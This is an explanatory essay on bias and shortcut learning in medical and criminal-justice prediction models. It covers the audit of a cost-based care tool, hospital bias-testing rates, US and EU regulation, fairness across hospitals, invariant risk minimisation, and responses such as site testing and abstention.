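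The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The tool calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

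### How the auditors found the fault

Obermeyer and colleagues made three comparisons:

1. They compared illness in Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.
2. They compared costs at the same score and found little difference. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995.
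3. They compared costs at the same level of illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis.

An auditor who made only the second comparison would have passed the tool, because it predicted cost about equally well for both populations. Finding the fault required patients' scores, their race and medical records showing how ill they were. Explaining it also required insurance claims and knowing what the tool was trained to predict. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for a commercial product, but a hospital already has the data for the first comparison and could make it without the developer's help.

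The first comparison may understate the gap, because patients who get less care probably have more undiagnosed illnesses, which would be missing from the count of chronic conditions.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance, and changing what the model is trained to predict has a smaller effect.

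### What a different label changed

The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the selected group |
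|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected under the new label accounted for less of the total spending than those selected by cost, but almost as much of the avoidable spending. A health system that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by making the change.

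The tool's developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but used a label that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the developer and the researchers were planning to build similar improvements into a later version.

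Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Why this is a wrong target

As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the model's predictions were accurate for its label but wrong for what people wanted to know. Suppose each chronic condition adds $3,000 a year to a White patient's costs and $2,400 to a Black patient's, and a programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000. A White patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five, even if the cost predictions are exactly right for both. Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because past spending is an input and reflects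 the same difference in care.

The fault resembles a shortcut because cost usually rises with illness, is easier to measure, and gives good results on the ordinary test. But the remedies for shortcuts would not have fixed it. An external test scored against cost would probably not have revealed the problem, since the developer's national data contained the same pattern. Balancing the training data by race would not have made cost a better measure of illness.

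A developer can sometimes spot a wrong target before training. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend drawing a diagram of what causes what, including causes that nobody has recorded. For this tool, a simple version would be:

illness → cost ← access to care ← race

The diagram makes it clear that two equally ill patients can have different costs.

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect target. The programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and its designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Testing that assumption would require estimating how each patient would do with and without the extra help.

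### How many hospitals test for bias

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive models linked to their electronic records, up from 66% a year earlier. The hospitals that used such models reported how many of them they evaluated:

| Evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
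|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, some or a few models | 17% | 11% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias, some or a few models | 29% | 17% |

The share of hospitals that tested at least some models for bias barely changed, from 73% to 74%, but hospitals tested more of their models. In 2024, another 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for bias, a surprisingly large share given that the respondent was typically the chief information officer.

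The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reported a lower figure for 2023, saying that only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias. In the federal analysis, the same share tested all or most of their models, so the lower figure probably leaves out hospitals that tested only a few.

Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, but 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from the company that supplied their record system. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that predicted inpatients' risks were also more likely to evaluate their models locally than those that used models for outpatient follow-up. The cost tool was used to choose outpatients for extra care, and 87% of hospitals with predictive models used them to identify high-risk outpatients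 in 2024.

Chang and colleagues do not report what the hospitals measured, what they found or whether they changed anything. These details matter because a hospital that checked the 2019 tool only against actual costs could truthfully report that it had tested for bias. Local tests can find serious faults, as the Michigan audits of Epic's sepsis model did, but only if the hospital chooses a suitable outcome and time.

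### The US non-discrimination rule

US hospitals that receive federal health funding have a legal duty that applies specifically to such tools. It is section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations, published in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's continuously updated online code. The section has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
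- It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes.
- It must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The second and third duties took effect in May 2025. The rule covers simple checklists as well as software. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) interprets the rule to include risk prediction and resource allocation. It would therefore cover a tool like the cost predictor.

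The duty to identify tools applies only to inputs that measure the listed attributes, so it would not cover most unnamed shortcuts. A hospital's X-ray marker, for example, measures none of those attributes. It is less clear how the duty applies to an X-ray from which a network can infer a patient's race, since no separate input records race.

Because the cost tool used age and sex, the rule would have required a hospital to identify it and try to reduce the risk of discrimination. A careful hospital might then have compared Black and White patients and found the problem. But the rule does not require any particular test, so another might have checked only age and sex.

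The general ban on discrimination is broader, since it applies even if nobody has identified the cue. Its force depends on what counts as discrimination, and recent changes to US civil rights rules have made that less certain.

A federal court struck down parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the others remain in force.

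The change in July 2026 could matter more. HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the civil rights law that bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Under that liability, a hospital could be held responsible for a practice that harmed one racial group more than another, even unintentionally. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

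LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains that the change is limited to Title VI, so it did not repeal section 92.210. But the law behind section 92.210 refers to Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and uses the same enforcement mechanisms. It is therefore uncertain whether an unintended racial gap still violates the section. If it does not, that is a serious weakness, because the cost tool's racial bias appears to have been unintended. Claims about age, sex or disability rest on other laws.

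The new rule may also affect how hospitals correct a tool. HHS removed a provision that had allowed funding recipients to give special consideration to race to make a programme's benefits more widely available. Adding points to Black patients' scores could now be legally riskier. Training the tool to predict illness instead of cost should be safer, since this doesn't require adding race to the model.

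### Transparency rules and medical devices

A hospital that buys a finished tool may not know its inputs, which would make it harder to meet its duty to identify decision-support tools that rely on attributes measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. HHS expected a separate rule to help. As DLA Piper described that rule in 2024, hospitals with certified record software would be able to learn from the developer whether a tool relied on such attributes.

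This kind of disclosure would reveal a known use of age, but not a cue the developer had missed. With the cost tool, the hospital would have learned, correctly, that race was not an input. A hospital would also need to know what the tool was trained to predict and compare that with what it bought the tool to do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Boland and colleagues describe 2023 guidelines in which the FDA asks developers to explain their performance measures, how they would tell users about potential biases, and how they would deal with new or previously unidentified biases. The last request is not limited to protected attributes, so it could cover spurious cues such as a scanner or a chest drain. But a good plan for handling new biases does not ensure that a developer can detect them.

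They add that FDA approval often requires showing that a product is practically equivalent to an existing system. A new model could therefore be approved even if it relies on the same shortcut as the existing one. If an existing model recognises collapsed lungs partly by the chest drains used to treat them, a new model that does the same could look equivalent on the same images.

### Court tools and the EU AI Act

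In December 2025, the US Justice Department made a similar change to its Title VI regulations, rescinding a provision that barred organisations it funds from using criteria with racially discriminatory effects (Federal Register, 2025). This probably weakens one way of challenging a risk score used by a court or probation service that receives Justice Department money. A gap in false positive rates like the one in Broward County would not by itself prove intentional discrimination.

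The European Union's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk, along with systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

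These duties were originally due to apply to court systems in August 2026 and to medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrote in August 2026 that a political agreement had postponed the high-risk requirements while officials complete standards and guidance.

Article 10 covers biases that endanger health, whether or not they involve race or sex, so it has a better chance of catching an unlisted shortcut than the US duty to identify listed attributes. It also requires developers to consider the specific setting where people will use a system, which should encourage them to collect data there. Developers may still miss the cue, because a procedure such as G-AUDIT can screen only recorded attributes.

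The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. They must describe how they will use the system, who may be affected, the risks, and how people can seek redress. The assessment could reveal a poor choice of target, especially if patients or defendants take part. But Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that the Act only encourages such participation "where appropriate".

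### Can an audit approve the wrong objective?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has decided what to predict may certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering" because a political choice becomes a technical target and reaches the public with an auditor's approval. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

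The criticism is right about audits that test a model only against its own label. But an audit can also question the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared the scores with illness. Some frameworks encourage such questioning. Ragnedda and Ruiu acknowledge that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in its guidance, asks organisations to document a system's purpose and decide whether using AI is appropriate at all.

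They also claim that requiring developers to name and justify their proxies would have made it impossible to treat the choice of cost as a minor modelling decision. That seems too optimistic. The industry was already open about predicting cost, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used tools, including this one, judged them by how well they predicted it. The developer could also have given a reasonable justification, because sicker patients usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money.

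A written justification would be more useful if auditors had to check it against an outcome the developer had not used as the label. Hospitals can often do this with diagnoses and laboratory results in their own records. This is harder for courts because little evidence of offending comes from sources other than the police.

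## When the distribution of cues cannot be controlled

Weighting worked on the 1,000 patients because the developer knew about the marker, had recorded it for everyone and had 50 patients in each rare group. A hospital or court that uses a finished model often has none of these advantages. It also cannot keep the correlations fixed, because hospitals replace scanners, police change where they patrol, and the mix of patients or cases varies from year to year.

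### Many cues at once

One yes-or-no cue and a yes-or-no label make four groups, and each further cue doubles the number. Suppose every cue appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of well ones, independently of the other cues among patients with the same diagnosis. Ill patients with none of the cues soon become very rare:

| Cues | Groups | Ill patients with none of the cues, per 1,000 patients | Patients needed to expect 50 of them |
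|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.05 | 1,000,000 |

Cues in real data are rarely independent. For example, a portable scanner, a particular ward and that ward's style of marker tend to occur together. As a result, more patients have none of these cues, but few have only one, and a developer needs patients with only one cue to separate the cues' effects.

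Many cues are also missing from the records. Even in an audit built to screen many attributes, Drenkow and colleagues left out every skin image that lacked a value for any attribute they were checking.

In a test closer to practice, Fay and colleagues linked fluid around the lungs to patients' sex in the training X-rays but left its correlations with age and other lung diseases unchanged. On test images with reversed correlations, their method, MIMM-X, scored 70.2%, compared with 69.4% for rebalancing and 57.4% for ordinary training. On balanced images, all three scored between 71% and 73%.

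Suppressing one cue can make a model rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this the Whac-a-Mole effect, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language-model research, describes the same finding. Suppose the 1,000 patients had a second marker as strong as the first, and the developer balanced only the first. The best predictor would follow the second marker whenever it conflicted with the genuine sign, and would still score 90% at the training hospitals. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that developers usually test a repaired model on data without the known shortcut, and that this test does not show whether the model now uses relevant evidence.

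*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that general-purpose penalties on a model's weights fail when the spurious cue correlates with genuine concepts that nobody has identified. For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of two genuine signs, and in the training data a cue equals that sum. A penalty on the total size of the weights is 2 if the model uses the signs and 1 if it uses the cue, so the trained model uses only the cue. A penalty on the squared weights gives the cue a weight of 2/3 and each sign 1/3.

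Developers can also train on edited inputs, for example by replacing a background without changing the label. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that, in practice, any set of edits covers only some of the spurious cues. The model can still use the others instead of genuine signs.

### Fairness that does not carry over

The largest test of whether a correction still works on data from elsewhere used chest X-rays. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, published in a journal in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the MIMIC images from Boston. They trained one model for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other collections,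 from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

In the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, "no finding" models with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between populations.

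A model's AUC in Boston predicted its AUC at other hospitals well, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. It ranged from 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured across age groups, to −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs, with fairness measured across combined groups of sex and race. In the negative cases, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would tend to pick one of the less fair ones for other hospitals.

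Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen:

gap at new site = gap at home + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

Yang and colleagues describe a "no finding" model trained on Stanford's CheXpert images. On Stanford patients, it wrongly called ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. On Boston patients, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of about three points. Removing the small gap at Stanford could not have prevented this, because the move to Boston affected women and men differently.

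A developer without external data has to choose a model using only the original data. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. On average, picking the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps on the external datasets than picking the model that was fairest on the original data. Adversarial training, which penalises such encoding, did best among the training methods.

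The study's evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. Its p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, are far smaller than 42 comparisons can produce, so the researchers probably treated resampled copies of the results as independent observations. Only one of the external datasets recorded race. The researchers also chose decision thresholds separately for each dataset, which a new hospital could do only with its own labelled images.

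### Less encoding or none?

More recently, researchers have argued against removing demographic information completely. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals. The first, overall matching, gives a model's features the same distribution in, say, women and men. The second, matching within each diagnosis, makes the distribution the same in ill women as in ill men, and the same in well women as in well men.

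Overall matching forces errors if the disease is more common in one population, because the model must then flag the same share of each:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |base rate in A − base rate in B|

If a model must flag the same share of two populations, and 10% of one and 30% of the other are ill, its error rates on the two must add up to at least 20 percentage points. For example, a model that flags only the ill patients in the first population, and all of them, can flag only 10% of the second, so it misses at least two thirds of the ill patients there.

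Matching within each diagnosis avoids this problem and also holds when base rates change. If ill women and ill men have matching features, they still match when more women fall ill, provided that the disease looks the same as before. Overall matching no longer holds because the mix of ill and well women has changed.

Parikh and colleagues tested overall matching and matching within each diagnosis on CheXpert X-rays for fluid in the lungs, after removing half of the women with the condition. With ordinary training, error rates for women and men differed by 10 points. Overall matching reduced this gap to 5 points and matching within each diagnosis reduced it to 2, while AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. However, the gap in the share of positive predictions that were correct rose from 8 points to 16 with overall matching and 13 with matching within each diagnosis. On COMPAS data, overall matching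 lowered AUC from 0.71 to 0.64, and matching within each re-arrest outcome lowered it to 0.69.

Adversarial training did well for Yang and colleagues even though it aims at overall matching. Parikh and colleagues suggest that such methods help because they fail to remove all the information. In their own X-ray models, the strongest overall matching still let a classifier predict sex with an AUC of 0.62, down from 0.98. This explanation would reconcile the two studies, and it suggests that developers should reduce unnecessary encoding without trying to eliminate it. But Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at another hospital.

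The same is true of Askari and Golnari's erasure experiment, which narrowed the age gap in underdiagnosis. They used data from all their patients, including the test patients, to calculate what to erase, and they describe the erasure as a tool for analysis rather than a method ready for use.

### What one pooled dataset cannot reveal

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that an algorithm cannot find the stable evidence from pooled data alone. Their counterexample, adapted here to medicine, has two findings, A and B, recorded at two hospitals with equal numbers of patients. The table shows how often each finding matches the diagnosis in two possible worlds.

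| | A, hospital 1 | A, hospital 2 | B, hospital 1 | B, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: A is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| World 2: B is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Pooling the hospitals gives identical data in both worlds. Both findings match the diagnosis for 63.75% of patients, only A for 11.25%, only B for 21.25% and neither for 3.75%. Suppose the unstable finding matches only 10% of the time at a third hospital. A model that follows A scores 75% there in world 1 and 10% in world 2, while a model that follows B scores 10% in world 1 and 85% in world 2. More patients would not show which finding is stable, because the pooled data are the same in both worlds. This is worse than the underspecification described earlier, where a test on different data could at least separate the models.

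Some methods try to infer the missing hospital labels, usually on the assumption that an ordinary model has learned the spurious cue. Just Train Twice relies on a similar assumption. Lin and colleagues tested one such method on coloured digits. When shape was the stable feature, the method scored 67.2% on data where the colour correlation had reversed. When they made colour the stable feature and reversed the correlation with shape, the method scored 17.8%.

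### Invariant risk minimisation

If the records show which hospital each patient came from, the two worlds are easy to tell apart. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed a training objective to use this information, which developers normally destroy by pooling and shuffling their data. It looks for features Φ and a final classifier w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ at every hospital e

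where R_e is the mean loss at hospital e. The condition means that no hospital could improve the predictions by fitting its own classifier to the same features. Finding B fails this condition in world 1. Hospital 2 would give it a log-odds weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, while hospital 1 would give it ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Finding A has the same best weight at both.

Solving this exactly is very difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a simpler version:

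minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w × Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the score and w is a single number that multiplies it. The penalty is zero if no hospital would gain from making all its scores slightly more or less extreme. With the correct source labels, this version reached 66.4% and 84.7% in Lin and colleagues' two experiments on digits.

The simpler version can fail even on tiny problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a sign that was wrong for 10% of patients everywhere and a cue that was wrong for 20% at one training site, 25% at the other, and 90% at a new site. The exact method ignored the cue and had a squared-error loss of 0.18 at the new site, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simpler version. All three made the same yes-or-no predictions, so the differences in loss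 came from their confidence scores. The penalty measures only whether rescaling all the scores would help, so errors in individual scores can cancel out.

Even the exact objective of invariant risk minimization requires many different training sites. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* for a linear model with unlimited patients from each site. The method recovers the right predictor if there are more training sites than dimensions of spurious features, and otherwise relies on spurious features, so ten such dimensions would require 11 hospitals. For non-linear models, they proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and look right at every training site, yet be wrong for almost every patient at sites where the spurious correlations reverse.

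Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that ordinary training frequently beats methods of this kind on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: the available sites often do not reveal which features are stable, and the stable features may predict poorly. A critical-care study, *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), is consistent with the second reason. Its model did better with all the variables than with only the direct causes of the outcome, although using only the direct causes gives a better worst-case guarantee.

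### What information is enough

Lin and colleagues showed that a developer does not need exact source labels if other information, such as the date or place of each image, meets two conditions. First, the information must not help predict the label once the genuine signs are known. Second, for every spurious cue, it must be possible to use the information to split the data into groups in which the cue relates differently to the label.

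Medical data can easily break both conditions. Suppose a genuine sign appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of well ones at every hospital. Where half the patients are ill, a patient with the sign has an 80% chance of being ill. Where 10% are ill, the chance is 31%. Knowing the hospital therefore adds information about whether the patient is ill, and a method that looks for constant predictions may reject a genuine sign. Chest drains can break the second condition because their link with collapsed lungs is much the same at every hospital. A radiologist who knows what a drain is for can still rule out that cue, but this medical knowledge is also extra information.

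A small labelled sample from the new site can help too. Kostin and colleagues studied linear regression with M candidate models trained elsewhere, some of which use only features that may be stable. To pick the best one reliably, the number of labelled patients needed from the new site is roughly proportional to

log M / Δ

where Δ is the difference in squared error between the best candidate and its closest rival there. Halving the difference doubles the number of patients needed. Simple cross-validation can need a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the difference quadruples it. No method can reliably improve on the first figure by more than a constant factor. The result also assumes plenty of data from the original sites, and nobody should read an exact sample size for an image classifier from it.

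### When predictions change the next training data

A model can also change the correlations itself, because people act on its scores and the results enter the next training set. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain sign die under ordinary care and 10% die with intensive care. A hospital gives intensive care to anyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%. Each year it retrains its model on the previous year's patients, 1,000 of whom have the sign.

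| Year | Predicted risk | Intensive care? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 |

The first model's correct predictions make the second model dangerously wrong. The asthma example showed the same pattern, but here the first model created it. Training on all past years, including one before the first model was introduced, only delays the mistake. The predicted risk falls to 25%, then 20%, then 17.5%, at which point the hospital withdraws the care.

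Detention removes the label instead of changing it, so a court that jails people because of high scores makes the selective labels problem worse.

Policing can create the labels a model learns from. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a month, and each patrol leads to arrests for 5% of the crimes in its area. Police divide ten patrols in proportion to the previous month's arrests. If they start with six patrols in one neighbourhood and four in the other, they make 30 and 20 arrests. This seems to justify the same division next month, so the records never show that crime is equal. If commanders also move one patrol to the area with more arrests, the arrests become 35 and 15, and the apparent gap in crime grows.

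### Choosing a response

The available responses differ in how well the evidence supports them and in what they cost.

| Response | Support | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at each site | Direct evidence that accuracy and fairness change between sites | Many labelled local cases |
| Monitoring after deployment | Yang and colleagues recommend it but did not test it | Late labels, which the model's use may have changed |
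| Local retraining | Kostin and colleagues' proofs for a simpler task, choosing and combining linear models | The model may learn local shortcuts |
| Randomised collection of labels | Basic sampling theory | Extra tests, and serious ethical limits |
| Abstention | Works if the model can detect conflicting evidence | More cases for people to decide |
| Not using a model | Avoids the model's errors | Keeps the errors of existing practice |

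Site testing, such as the Michigan tests of Epic's sepsis model, has the best support and should come first. But a test of fairness needs more patients than one might expect. To measure a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 points, a hospital needs

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

ill patients in each population it wants to compare. If 5% of patients have the disease, that means labelling about 4,900 patients per population. Small hospitals would probably have to pool their tests with similar ones, at the risk of hiding differences between them.

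Monitoring is necessary because a site test goes out of date. Changes in inputs, such as a new scanner, are easy to track but do not show whether predictions have become worse. Outcomes do show this, but the two-year re-arrest label used in Broward County would take two years to reveal a fault. Treatment can also make a useful model appear to deteriorate, because a warning that leads to life-saving care is recorded as a false alarm.

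Local retraining can correct for a different base rate or different equipment, but it can also teach the model local shortcuts, and repeated retraining can cause the cycle described in the intensive-care example. Using local data to choose among a few existing models takes fewer resources and is less likely to introduce new shortcuts.

Randomised collection can supply labels that ordinary practice never records. Suppose a hospital tests everyone the model flags and a random 5% of the 10,000 patients it does not flag. If 10 of those 500 are ill, the model has missed about 200 ill patients in total, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 360. An extra blood test may be acceptable, but randomly withholding intensive care from patients who need it or randomly jailing defendants is not. Where doctors disagree about a treatment, a randomised trial may still be possible.

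Abstention means that the model gives no prediction when its confidence is low. In the example of 1,000 patients, the model is 97% confident when the marker and the sign agree and 69% confident when they conflict. Suppose it abstains below 90%:

| Marker at the new hospital | Patients without a prediction | Accuracy for the others |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in training | 26% | 97% |
| No correlation | 50% | 80% |
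| Reversed correlation | 74% | 31% |

Abstention alone is therefore poor protection, since the model remains 97% confident when it is usually wrong. But a hospital would be able to tell that something had changed from the rise in abstentions from 26% to 74%, without any new labels. A model that had learned only the marker would detect no conflict and give no such warning.

Each of these options should be compared with not using a model. What is lost by not using one depends on how good the existing decisions are. Doctors and judges also rely on misleading cues, so rejecting a model does not remove the problem. The case for rejecting one is clearest where no acceptable test could reveal its errors, as with scores for defendants whom every judge would detain.
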